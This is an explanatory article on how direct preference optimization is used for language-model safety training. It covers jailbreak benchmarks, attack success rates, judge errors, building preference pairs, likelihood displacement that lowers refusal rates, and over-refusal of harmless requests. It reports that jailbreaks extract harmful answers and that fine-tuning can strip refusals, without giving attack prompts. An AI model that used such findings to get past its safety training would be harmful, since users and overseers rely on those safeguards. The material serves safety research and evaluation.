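# Depth and robustness of safety behavior trained with direct preference methods

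## What preference training for safety does, and how safety is measured

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses, one better than the other, to make the better response more probable relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning, and other direct preference methods have since been developed from it. DPO can be used for safety training by making the better response in each pair a refusal or some other safe answer. How well this training works depends on whether the safe behavior holds when users try to get around it and whether it lasts through later changes to the model.

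A chat model usually goes through three stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including abusive or dangerous text, because the training text includes such material. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model then learns to imitate given responses, such as good answers to users' questions. Finally, in preference training, it learns from comparisons between responses. Comparisons are cheaper to collect because, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, people can often judge which of two answers is better more easily than they can write an expert answer.

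A safety preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses. Suppose a user asks for a message making fun of a classmate's stammer. One response reads, "I'd rather not mock someone's stammer. If he did something that upset you, I can help you tell him so." The other begins "Sure, here's one that will sting" and delivers the insult. The first is the chosen response and the second is the rejected response, which are the usual terms according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang et al., 2025). The training code treats this pair the same as one about prose style, so anything the model learns about harm has to come from the contrast between the two responses.

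### The DPO loss

The loss is the number that training tries to make small. For DPO it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big]$$

with

$$m=\beta\Big(\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\big]-\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\big]\Big)$$

The prompt is $x$, the chosen response is $y_w$ ("w" for winning), and the rejected response is $y_l$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $\mathcal{D}$, the dataset of pairs. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy that normally comes straight from SFT. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The positive constant $\beta$ controls how close training keeps the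 model to the reference. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller shift in probability is enough to lower the loss. The margin $m$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' gains in log-probability relative to the reference model.

In an example pair, training raises the log-probability of the refusal from −10 under the reference model to −8 and lowers that of the harmful answer from −20 to −24. Values this low are normal because each describes one exact wording out of countless possible ones. The refusal has gained 2 and the harmful answer has lost 4, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 4) = 0.6. The loss is $-\log\sigma(0.6)$, about 0.44, down from 0.69 at the start of training, when every margin is zero.

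DPO counts only changes since the reference model, so the loss starts at 0.69 even though the reference model already assigned the refusal a far higher probability than the harmful answer. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the refusal's log-probability had fallen from −10 to −12 while the harmful answer's fell from −20 to −28, the margin would again be 0.6 and the loss would be the same, although the model would be less likely to produce that refusal than before.

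How much a pair changes the model depends on its margin $m$. The gradient, which is the direction and size of each training step, raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. Leaving out the constant $\beta$, the weight is 0.5 at a margin of zero, 0.35 at the worked pair's margin of 0.6, 0.05 at 3 and 0.0025 at 6. Pairs that the model already separates widely therefore contribute almost nothing, and training concentrates on those it still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weight could make the model's output degenerate. The weighting also has a drawback for safety data, because a thousand pairs with blatant requests teach the model little more once it has separated them.

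Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, uses the same comparisons but trains in two steps. Developers first train a separate reward model to score chosen responses higher than rejected ones. Then the chat model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often PPO (proximal policy optimization), shifts the chat model towards responses that score well. A penalty, again with strength $\beta$, keeps the chat model from drifting far from the reference model. PPO also needs another network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect, and Liu and colleagues note that this adds to the computation and memory it requires. Standard DPO has no reward model and no sampling during training, which is why the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens it to supervised learning.

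The two methods share an objective, and the DPO loss follows from it in a few lines. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward, the model that best trades reward against the penalty is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The troublesome term $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model, a standard account of how people choose between two options, makes the probability of preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ equal to $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. Both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels, and what remains is the expression inside the DPO loss.

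DPO and RLHF have the same ideal solution, but they train differently in practice. RLHF keeps scoring the model's current outputs, whereas DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, so it does not directly lower the probability of a harmful answer that resembles nothing in the set. The original DPO experiments could not have exposed this kind of weakness because they did not test resistance to attack. They covered sentiment control, summarization and single-turn dialogue, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Later variants change the loss, some by adding an explicit constraint on harm.

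### Four questions inside the word "safe"

The easiest safety test is to submit undisguised harmful requests and count how many the model refuses. It is also the test closest to what the model learned from the preference pairs.

It is harder to measure whether safety behavior holds under jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt or input manipulation that gets a safety-trained model to answer a harmful request. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes a jailbreak as a transformation of a request that the model would normally refuse, and counts it as successful if the response fulfills the intent of the original request. Since attackers keep inventing transformations, a good result covers only the ones tested.

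A model can also refuse everything a tester sends and still have the harmful capability. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 70B, using forbidden questions that all three models refused by default. Most of the jailbreaks worked poorly, but with the most effective one for each question, the models averaged between 0.95 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 is a fully specific and convincing answer. Choosing the highest of 37 scores favors answers that were mistakenly scored too high, so these averages are probably slightly inflated, but the models clearly had the knowledge. A failed jailbreak doesn't show that the capability is gone, because the attack may have been weak. Research on toxic vectors, which are components inside a model that promote toxic words, examines more directly whether the capability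 remains.

Last, the behavior may not survive further training. Companies and hobbyists routinely fine-tune released models on their own data, which could remove even a refusal that resists every prompt. Most jailbreak tests don't measure this. Xu and colleagues' evaluation excludes attackers who can fine-tune the model or use prefilling, which means fixing the first words of the response so that the model has to continue from them. The exclusion is reasonable for a study of prompts, but it means that a low score there is no evidence about a model whose weights anyone can download.

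### Rates and benchmarks

Three rates recur in this literature. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that a judge, usually an automated one, finds the model to have answered harmfully. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model declines, often because they resemble harmful ones. ASR and refusal rate on harmful requests need not add up to 100%. Out of 100 such requests, a model might refuse 70, answer 20 harmfully and produce gibberish for the other 10, giving a refusal rate of 70% and an ASR of 20%. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but an over-refusal rate of 100%, so either rate alone can make a model look better than it is.

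The requests come from standard collections. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has 510 harmful behaviors: 200 plain requests, 100 requests for copyrighted text, 100 that refer to an accompanying passage and 110 that come with an image. Only 400 of these apply to text-only models, and requests for song lyrics and book passages make up a quarter of any average over those 400. StrongREJECT, by Souly and colleagues, has 313 questions in six categories, including violence, disinformation and illegal goods. Each question has a checkable answer that a person with internet access could write within an hour, so a judge can tell a real answer from an empty one. HEx-PHI, which Qi and colleagues released in 2023 with a study of fine-tuning, has 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories from the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI.

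Tests for over-refusal use harmless prompts that look dangerous. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) has 250 of them, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2024) is larger. It has 80,000 harmless prompts that seem toxic, including a hard subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts.

The measured attack success rate (ASR) depends on how many tries are made at each request. If a model has a 1% chance of answering a harmful request on any one try, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 tries is $1-0.99^{392}$, or 98%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, chose 392 because an earlier paper had reported an ASR of 0.89 for its own attack, using the best of 392 responses, and 0.31 for a rival attack, using a single response. They also sent 160 supposedly harmful prompts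 from another study to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak. With very random sampling, at least one of 50 responses counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The study that supplied the prompts had reported 31%, using one try per prompt and a different judge. Some of the prompts were harmless, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps, so some of the responses counted as unsafe were appropriate answers.

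### How the judge changes the score

A judge may be a search for refusal phrases, a classifier trained for the job, or a general language model with written instructions. Judges differ first in what they count. Mazeika and colleagues count a clear attempt: a malicious script that does not run is still a success for the attacker, because the model tried to write it. Souly and colleagues want to know how useful the response is. Their score is

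$$(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

with "refused" either 0 or 1 and the other two terms between 0 and 1, so a willing but vacuous reply scores near zero. For someone asking whether preference training taught a model to decline, the attempt is arguably the better thing to count. Usefulness matters more to someone estimating misuse.

Automated judges also make mistakes. Souly and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,361 responses from 0 to 1 and compared the median rating with the output of nine automated judges. The table covers five of these judges.

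| Judge | Average error against human ratings | Rank correlation with human ordering of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.208 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI moderation tool | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, written instructions | +0.012 | 0.846 |

The phrase search overrates the average response by almost half the scale, and it tends to rank weaker jailbreaks above stronger ones. The researchers traced these errors to jailbreaks degrading the model's answers. When they applied the same 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, the ones that best overcame refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. A judge that checks only for refusals gives the resulting nonsense full marks. The HarmBench classifier did nearly as well as StrongREJECT, which had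 the advantage of being tested by its own developers.

Later studies have reported mixed results for that classifier. In a small comparison in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), it agreed with human labels on 82% of responses in one set and 90% in another, compared with 69% and 79% for ShieldLM. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports accuracy as low as 45% on some responses from Llama-3.1-8B, where guessing would get 50%, and finds three other judges close to chance as well. Much of the gap between the two studies comes from how the responses were selected. People labeled 6,642 responses for the second study, all of which another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. That filter removed plain refusals, which any judge gets right, so a classifier could score near chance on the remaining responses and still be fairly accurate across everything a model writes.

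A judge that wrongly flags harmless responses inflates the attack success rate (ASR), because ASR counts flagged responses. One attack in the study, Best-of-N, resubmits a request up to 10,000 times with random changes to its characters. If all 10,000 responses were harmless, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses would still flag about 100 of them, and under the usual rule a single flag makes the attack a success. When the researchers multiplied each ASR by the share of flagged responses that people also rated harmful, Best-of-N went from the most successful attack to the least in one comparison. The overall size of that share is uncertain because the paper reports 1,437 harmful responses and 5,205 harmless ones but gives the percentages as 78% and 22%, the reverse of what the counts imply. The paper also says that labels became rarer from "harmless" upwards, which supports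 the counts and would make the share about 22%.

For anyone comparing a model before and after DPO, the more awkward problem is a judge whose errors differ between the two. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected ASR as

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true rate of harmful answers, TPR the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. In their example two systems both have $\alpha=0.5$, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 on one system, the expected ASR is 0.60; with 0.76 and 0.16 on the other, it is 0.46. Equally safe systems end up 14 points apart. They cite a real case in which two judges often took a safe reply peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake that was rare on other models. Preference training changes how a model words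 its refusals, so it could plausibly shift a judge's error rates in the same way. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) goes further and concludes, from tests on smaller models, that a reported ASR can depend more on the judge than on the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack, which for a DPO study means checking by hand a sample of responses from before the training as well as after it.

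## Building the preference pairs

Someone building a safety dataset for DPO has to choose the prompts, a source for the refusals, a source for the harmful responses and the number of pairs. The worst mistakes concern the responses in each pair, and they can go unnoticed because the training loss still falls.

### Which prompts to include

Harmful requests make up the core of the dataset, and most developers take them from an existing collection. A dataset for a real product also needs contrast pairs, in which the question is harmless but looks dangerous and the preferred response answers it.

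Whether to include requests that already contain a jailbreak is a harder decision, but the evidence favors including some. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) varied the number of jailbreak examples in training from 0 to 160. As the number rose, models trained with DPO, SFT or both gave less useful answers to harmful requests, as measured by the StrongREJECT score.

It is less clear that the examples need to be varied. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) trained models with DPO on one to six dangerous topics and one to twelve attack styles. More variety lowered the attack success rate (ASR) in some cases, but not significantly. The trained models' ASR varied little between topics but much more between attack styles, and the most effective styles depended on the model. A builder who has to limit the dataset can therefore probably cut topics before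 jailbreak examples, but should still report results for each attack style, because an average would hide the styles that still often succeed.

The prompts also have to suit the model. If the model already refuses a request every time, its samples contain no harmful answer to use as the rejected response, and the pair may contrast two refusals.

### Where the refusal comes from

The refusals can be written by people, supplied by a stronger model, or generated by the model being trained. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the video platform Bilibili compared human-written refusals with self-generated ones while building Index-1.9B-Chat, a chat model with 1.9 billion parameters. In the first scheme, the chosen response was a refusal from a curated human-written collection, and the rejected response was the SFT model's ordinary answer. In the second,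 Bilibili used a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to tell the SFT model to refuse, and used that refusal as the chosen response.

The team adopted the self-generated refusals. Human-written refusals had high perplexity under the SFT model, meaning that the model gave their wording a low probability. According to Li and colleagues, training the model towards them inflated its refusal rate and caused catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities it had learned earlier. Self-generated refusals taught the model to decline unsafe requests without these side effects.

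The technical report gives no figures comparing human-written and self-generated refusals, and its one example suggests a second explanation. The example is a question about how to create a computer virus. The human-written refusal apologizes, says it can't answer for now and invites another question. The self-generated refusal explains what viruses do, mentions that spreading them is illegal and recommends antivirus software. The human-written text would fit any prompt, so training on it might well teach a model to refuse too widely, whoever wrote it. A fairer test would compare human and self-generated refusals that are equally specific.

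In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) do provide figures for a wider range of response sources. They took six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and gave each the same SFT, half of it on safety data. Then they ran DPO on 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset with human preference labels. They kept the prompts fixed and varied the source of the responses. To measure ASR, they gave each trained model 100 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5, counting only a 5 as a successful attack.

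| Source of the pair | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2.5-7B | Mean of all six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: the dataset's human-preferred response. Rejected: the model's own | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Chosen: GPT-4o's response. Rejected: the model's own | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Chosen: a larger open model's response. Rejected: the model's own | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
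| Best and worst from six similar-sized models, picked by a reward model | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Best and worst from eleven models, picked by a reward model | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| The dataset's original pairs, with human labels | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Best and worst of the model's own responses, picked by a reward model | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

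Self-generated pairs gave the lowest ASR on all six models, and a repeat with prompts from another dataset, HH-RLHF, supported the same conclusion. After training on pairs that combined GPT-4o's response with its own, Llama-2-7B answered more than half the requests harmfully. Benchmarks of general ability did not reveal these differences in safety. On Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, the average over five such benchmarks stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 regardless of where the pairs came from.

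With only 100 requests per model, small gaps in the table mean little, but a gap of 40 points is much too large to be noise. Two other limitations are more serious. Wang and colleagues describe the test as jailbreaking, but AdvBench consists of plain requests, so a low ASR here is weak evidence of resistance to disguised ones. They also report no ASR for the models before DPO, so it is unclear whether the worst pairs made the models less safe or just failed to help.

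The measured ASR also depends on the judge. For Llama-2-7B trained on self-generated pairs, it was 0.66 with a search for refusal phrases and 0.10 with GPT-4o. Part of that gap probably comes from refusals in unusual words. In one example, the model said the instruction was "not appropriate for this platform", which a search for "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" would miss.

Wang and colleagues attribute the main result to surface cues. When GPT-4o supplied the chosen responses, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, whereas with self-generated pairs it declined slowly and stayed fairly high. They also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. It separated the GPT-4o pairs almost perfectly, but the self-generated ones overlapped much more. A model can therefore reach a low loss on the GPT-4o pairs by learning to prefer GPT-4o's style, without learning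 anything about harm. Since DPO gives little weight to pairs with a large margin, once style has produced that margin, further training on those pairs teaches the model little about harm.

Nobody has identified the surface cue. The researchers started with pairs that set a human-preferred response against the model's own, which gave an ASR of 0.51, and tried to remove three candidate cues from them. Matching the average length of the two sides gave an ASR of 0.49, removing formatting debris gave 0.60, and keeping only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt gave 0.53. The surface-cue account fits the loss curves, but these controls did not help confirm it.

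Wrong labels could also explain part of the damage. The three worst schemes labeled responses as better or worse by source alone, without checking whether GPT-4o's answer was safer than the model's own. After SFT on safety data, the model's own answer would sometimes have been a good refusal. Using a reward model to pick from a mixed pool roughly halved the mean ASR. That change both corrects labels and breaks the link between source and label, so either or both could account for the improvement.

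Neither response in the original human-labeled pairs came from the model in training, yet these pairs produced a mean ASR of 0.26, less than half that of the schemes that paired an outside response with one of the model's own. The harm seems to come more from pairing responses by visibly different writers than from using outside text.

Outside safety, there is evidence that training on a model's own responses works better than training on another model's. Such responses are usually called on-policy data, which *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines as pairs generated by the model in training or by a recent checkpoint. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual tuning, EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings after DPO on its own responses. With responses from a different model, aya-3B, the gains never exceeded 1.7 points and were often zero or slightly negative. The researchers attribute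 the difference to the data's origin rather than its quality, since the aya-3B responses had worked well for training aya-3B itself. But responses good enough to improve aya-3B might do little to improve a model three times its size.

Generating fresh responses throughout training requires continual labeling, by people or an automated system. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* also describes a compromise that needs less labeling, which is to sample one batch from the model before DPO begins and mix it with existing pairs. Bilibili similarly sampled its self-generated refusals from the SFT model.

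### Where the harmful response comes from

The most convenient source of harmful responses is again the model itself. The builder sends it harmful requests and uses its answers as the rejected responses. This trains the model against harm it actually produces, although it may still give harmful answers that are unlike any in the pairs. The method stops being convenient when the model already refuses most of these requests, because two samples for the same prompt will then usually both be refusals. If the pipeline still ranks them, a safe response becomes the rejected one.

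Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that such pairs can make a model less safe. They used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models with moderate safety training. They kept 435 of the 450 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench and used 85% of those for training. For each prompt, they sampled two responses from the model, had a judge label each as a refusal or not, and ranked refusals above non-refusals. If both responses had the same label, a reward model broke the tie. Both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts.

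After one epoch of DPO (a single pass through the data), Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. None of the pairs contained an instruction to be helpful that could have competed with refusing. One pair's prompt asked for an email inviting retired women into a pyramid scheme, and although the two responses were nearly identical refusals, the model wrote the email after training.

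The cause is likelihood displacement, a fall in the probability of the chosen response during DPO. The DPO loss measures only a difference between the two responses, so it can improve while both become less likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the probability they lose must go to responses outside the pair, since probabilities add up to one. Displacement is harmless if the probability goes to a differently worded refusal. Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic when the probability goes to a response with a very different meaning, such as a harmful answer.

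#### Why similar responses push probability elsewhere

The effect is easiest to follow when each response is a single token. At each step, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector $h$. Every token $z$ in the vocabulary has a vector $W_z$ of the same length. The inner product of the two (multiply matching entries and add up the results) is the token's score, and a higher score means a higher probability. To make $y_w$ more likely relative to $y_l$, training moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$. That move also affects tokens that appear in neither response. For any such token,

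$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(z\mid x)=c\,\langle W_z,\;W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle+b$$

where $t$ is training time, the angle brackets stand for the inner product, $c$ is positive, and $b$ is the same for every such token. The tokens that gain most are those whose vectors point along the difference between chosen and rejected.

Suppose the preferred response is "No", the dispreferred response is "Never", and each token vector has two entries, one for how negative the word is and one for how mild. As invented values, let "No" be (2, 1), "Never" (3, −1) and "Yes" (−2, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 2), which points towards mildness and slightly away from negativity. Moving $h$ in that direction changes the score of "Never" in proportion to −5, of "No" to 0 and of "Yes" to +4. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. Training also adjusts the token vectors, which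 pushes "No" up, so displacement occurs only if the similarity between "No" and "Never" is strong enough to outweigh that push.

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" on one prompt at a time. The largest drop in the probability of "No" averaged 0.84, from 0.85 to 0.01. After five training steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen in every stable run, by an average of 0.40. By step 25, most of the probability had shifted to lowercase "no", which is harmless, so where the probability ends up can depend on when training stops. In Llama-3-8B, training the model to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" raised the probabilities of "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

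Long responses add a second source of similarity, because the model computes a new hidden vector before each token. From their analysis, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}=\Big\langle \sum_k h^{w}_k,\;\sum_{k'} h^{l}_{k'}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h^{w}_k\Big\|^2$$

Here $h^{w}_k$ is the hidden vector from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen response, and $h^{l}_{k'}$ is the same for the rejected response. The first term is large when the summed vectors of the two responses point the same way. The second term subtracts the squared length of the chosen response's summed vector. A high score predicts that the chosen response will lose probability. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the dataset, with no training.

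To test the score, the researchers ranked pairs from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose preference dataset, and trained models separately on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. In every model, the higher a group's CHES score, the more probability its chosen responses lost. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of their final hidden vectors, predicted almost none of this loss. The raw score also varies with length. The rejected response was often longer than the chosen one in high-scoring pairs and often shorter in low-scoring pairs, so the researchers used a length-corrected version for the safety data.

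#### Which pairs to remove

On the SORRY-Bench data, pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. Training only on pairs with two refusals, or only on pairs with two non-refusals, lowered refusal rates about as much as training on all the pairs. Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, about 18 pairs, and DPO on these raised the refusal rate. Training on all the pairs with an added SFT term, which directly rewards the chosen response, also raised the refusal rate, but by less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results to keeping 5%, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept.

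Surprisingly, the average log-probability of the chosen responses in Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell by 48.1 in the unfiltered run and 27.7 in the filtered one, even though the filtered model refused more often. Presumably, the probability lost by those exact refusals went to other refusals. A builder who sees the chosen log-probability fall therefore has reason to investigate, but can't tell from the curve alone whether the displacement is harmless or catastrophic.

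The fall in refusals may be partly due to the training settings. For each model and dataset, the researchers chose the largest learning rate at which training stayed stable. For the self-generated pairs this was $5\times10^{-6}$, ten times the rate that Wang and colleagues used, and a lower rate might do less damage. The models were also small by current standards. Still, the explanation has held up reasonably well. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies that attribute displacement to pairs with similar responses, although they measure similarity in different ways. Researchers are still working on displacement, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) is one of several attempts to remove it by changing the loss.

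The two responses in a pair should read as if the same writer produced them, but one should refuse and the other comply. This mostly reconciles the advice from these experiments with *More is Less*, where pairs from a single model did best. The two seem to conflict because responses from one model resemble each other more, and resemblance causes displacement. Wang and colleagues found something similar when they compared ASR with how well their classifier told the two sides apart. The safest models came from data of middling difficulty. Models seemed to learn style from pairs that were very easy to separate, and pairs that were very hard to separate differed too little in safety for models to learn anything from them.

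Razin and colleagues also trained on "gold" pairs, each containing a refusal and a harmful answer. A range of other models wrote the responses, and people labeled them. Training made the chosen responses more likely, and refusal rates didn't fall, although this run used a lower learning rate. A clear contrast in behavior thus protected the models even though the data contained none of their own responses.

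Most builders can apply the lesson without computing CHES scores. A judge has usually labeled every response already, so dropping pairs where both responses refuse or both comply requires no further labeling. For a prompt that produced two refusals, the builder can draw more samples until one complies, or leave the prompt out.

When the judge gives a risk score instead of a yes or no, two filters do a similar job. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) used a safer model's response as the chosen one and the original model's as the rejected one. It kept a pair only if the two risk scores differed by more than a set amount and the chosen response scored below a limit. With a minimum gap of 0.2 and a limit of 0.3, for example, a pair scoring 0.9 and 0.6 passes the gap test but is excluded because 0.6 is above the limit. Training on that pair would teach the model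 to prefer one harmful answer to another. Neither filter removes differences in style, and pairing two models' outputs did badly in *More is Less*. Arif and colleagues reported good results, but they trained only a short prefix placed before the user's input and left the model's own weights unchanged, so the results may not carry over to DPO on a whole model.

### How many pairs

Published safety datasets vary widely in size. Razin and colleagues started from about 370 pairs, Wang and colleagues used 10,000, and Bilibili's team built over 100,000, though these also covered writing and instruction following. More data helps in some settings. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, attacks became less effective as the DPO training data grew.

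But extra pairs can also do harm. Razin and colleagues show mathematically that adding a pair can lower the probability of another prompt's chosen response. The clearest case is when the chosen response for one prompt is the rejected response for another. This can easily happen by accident with stock refusals, since the same sentence may be chosen in one pair and rejected in another.

For this reason, the total number of pairs matters less than the number that pass a check for real contrast. The 18 filtered pairs raised refusal rates, while the full set lowered them. A smaller filtered set also beat a larger one in work on preserving safety through later training. Selection can discard most of the pool. *DOG-DPO* (2026), for example, uses 30,000 of 259,000 pairs in its main experiments. A sensible approach is to start with a few hundred or a few thousand clean pairs and add more only while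 the model's behavior keeps improving.

### Sampling from the trained model

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three attempts to make a 1.7-billion-parameter Portuguese-language model refuse harmful requests, two of them on the model's first generation. The team, at Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing, had DPO runs that looked successful in the training log but had no effect on the model.

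The first attempt used ready-made pairs from a public dataset and did not make the model safer. The second followed much of the advice above. The team generated the pairs with the model itself, pairing a good refusal with a harmful answer the model had actually given. A first round of 24 steps had no measurable effect. In a second round of 153 steps, with a higher learning rate, the margin reached 1.03, and the model ranked the chosen response above the rejected one in nearly every training pair. Yet it refused none of the 16 unseen harmful requests the team tested, and it did no better on prompts from its training data. The third attempt, on the newer model, used about 28,400 pairs that others had built, and it also failed.

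Likelihood displacement can't explain the result of the second attempt, because the chosen responses became more probable. They contributed +0.85 to the margin. If that figure includes $\beta$, as is usual, then with $\beta=0.1$ their log-probability rose by an average of 8.5. A rise of that size makes a refusal about 4,900 times as likely, but a refusal that started at one in a billion would still have a probability of only about one in 200,000. A margin has no maximum, so 1.03 isn't "perfect", as Menezes and colleagues call it. Even perfect accuracy only means that the margins have the right sign.

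The researchers attribute this to how training measures probability. During DPO, the model scores each token of the refusal given all the refusal's earlier tokens, but when it answers a user, it has to produce the first token itself. If a gain of 8.5 in the refusal's log-probability were spread evenly over 30 tokens, each token's log-probability would rise by about 0.28, making the opening word only a third more likely. A model that previously began a refusal 1% of the time would now do so about 1.3% of the time, even though it had become better at continuing one.

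SFT on refusals, mixed with helpful answers and general data, finally worked. The resulting model handled 97.2% of 218 unseen harmful requests safely. SFT rewards the refusal's opening token directly, however probable the harmful alternative is. This suggests using SFT first to teach refusal to models that comply with nearly everything, then DPO to sharpen the behavior. The evidence comes from one small model, and the successful SFT used better data than the early DPO attempts, so the comparison doesn't rule out that DPO could have worked there.

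The practical check is to sample from the model before and after DPO. Before training, the builder sets aside some harmful prompts and records the model's answers. After training, or preferably at several points during it, the builder samples answers to the same prompts, using the deployment sampling settings, and to some of the training prompts. If the model still complies with harmful training prompts, training has failed even on its own examples, and there is no need to look for a generalization problem. A falling refusal rate on prompts the model used to refuse suggests displacement, in which case the builder should check the pairs whose two responses are similar.

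Sixteen prompts can reveal a total failure but are too few to measure a modest improvement, because a model that refuses 0 out of 16 could still have a true refusal rate of almost 20%. Menezes and colleagues later used the larger set of 218 prompts for this reason. They also read the doubtful answers. Their automatic check had marked six of the final model's responses as non-refusals, but four were refusals in unexpected words and only one was harmful.

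## Measuring and reducing refusals of harmless requests

Sampling a model's answers to harmful prompts shows whether it refuses them, but not whether it also refuses harmless requests. If the chosen response is a refusal in every preference pair, the data has no examples where refusing is wrong, so the model can lower the DPO loss by making refusals more likely regardless of the prompt. The model may still answer harmless requests because earlier training taught it a good deal about what requests mean, but DPO on these pairs doesn't train it to keep doing so.

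Particular words often trigger over-refusal. For example, the phrase "my neighbor's garage" is harmless, but a model that has seen it only in requests it should refuse, such as one for help breaking into the garage, may come to refuse any request containing it. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) calls such harmless fragments refusal triggers. The study extracted them from harmful training prompts and compared the model's hidden vectors for the triggers with those for harmless test questions. The questions the model refused had vectors more similar to those of the triggers than the questions it answered did.

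General helpful data is therefore not very effective at reducing refusals of harmless requests. When the researchers mixed in Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, the model still refused many of these requests. In an SFT experiment on Llama 2, harmless prompts built from the refusal triggers kept refusals much lower, and the model still became safer.

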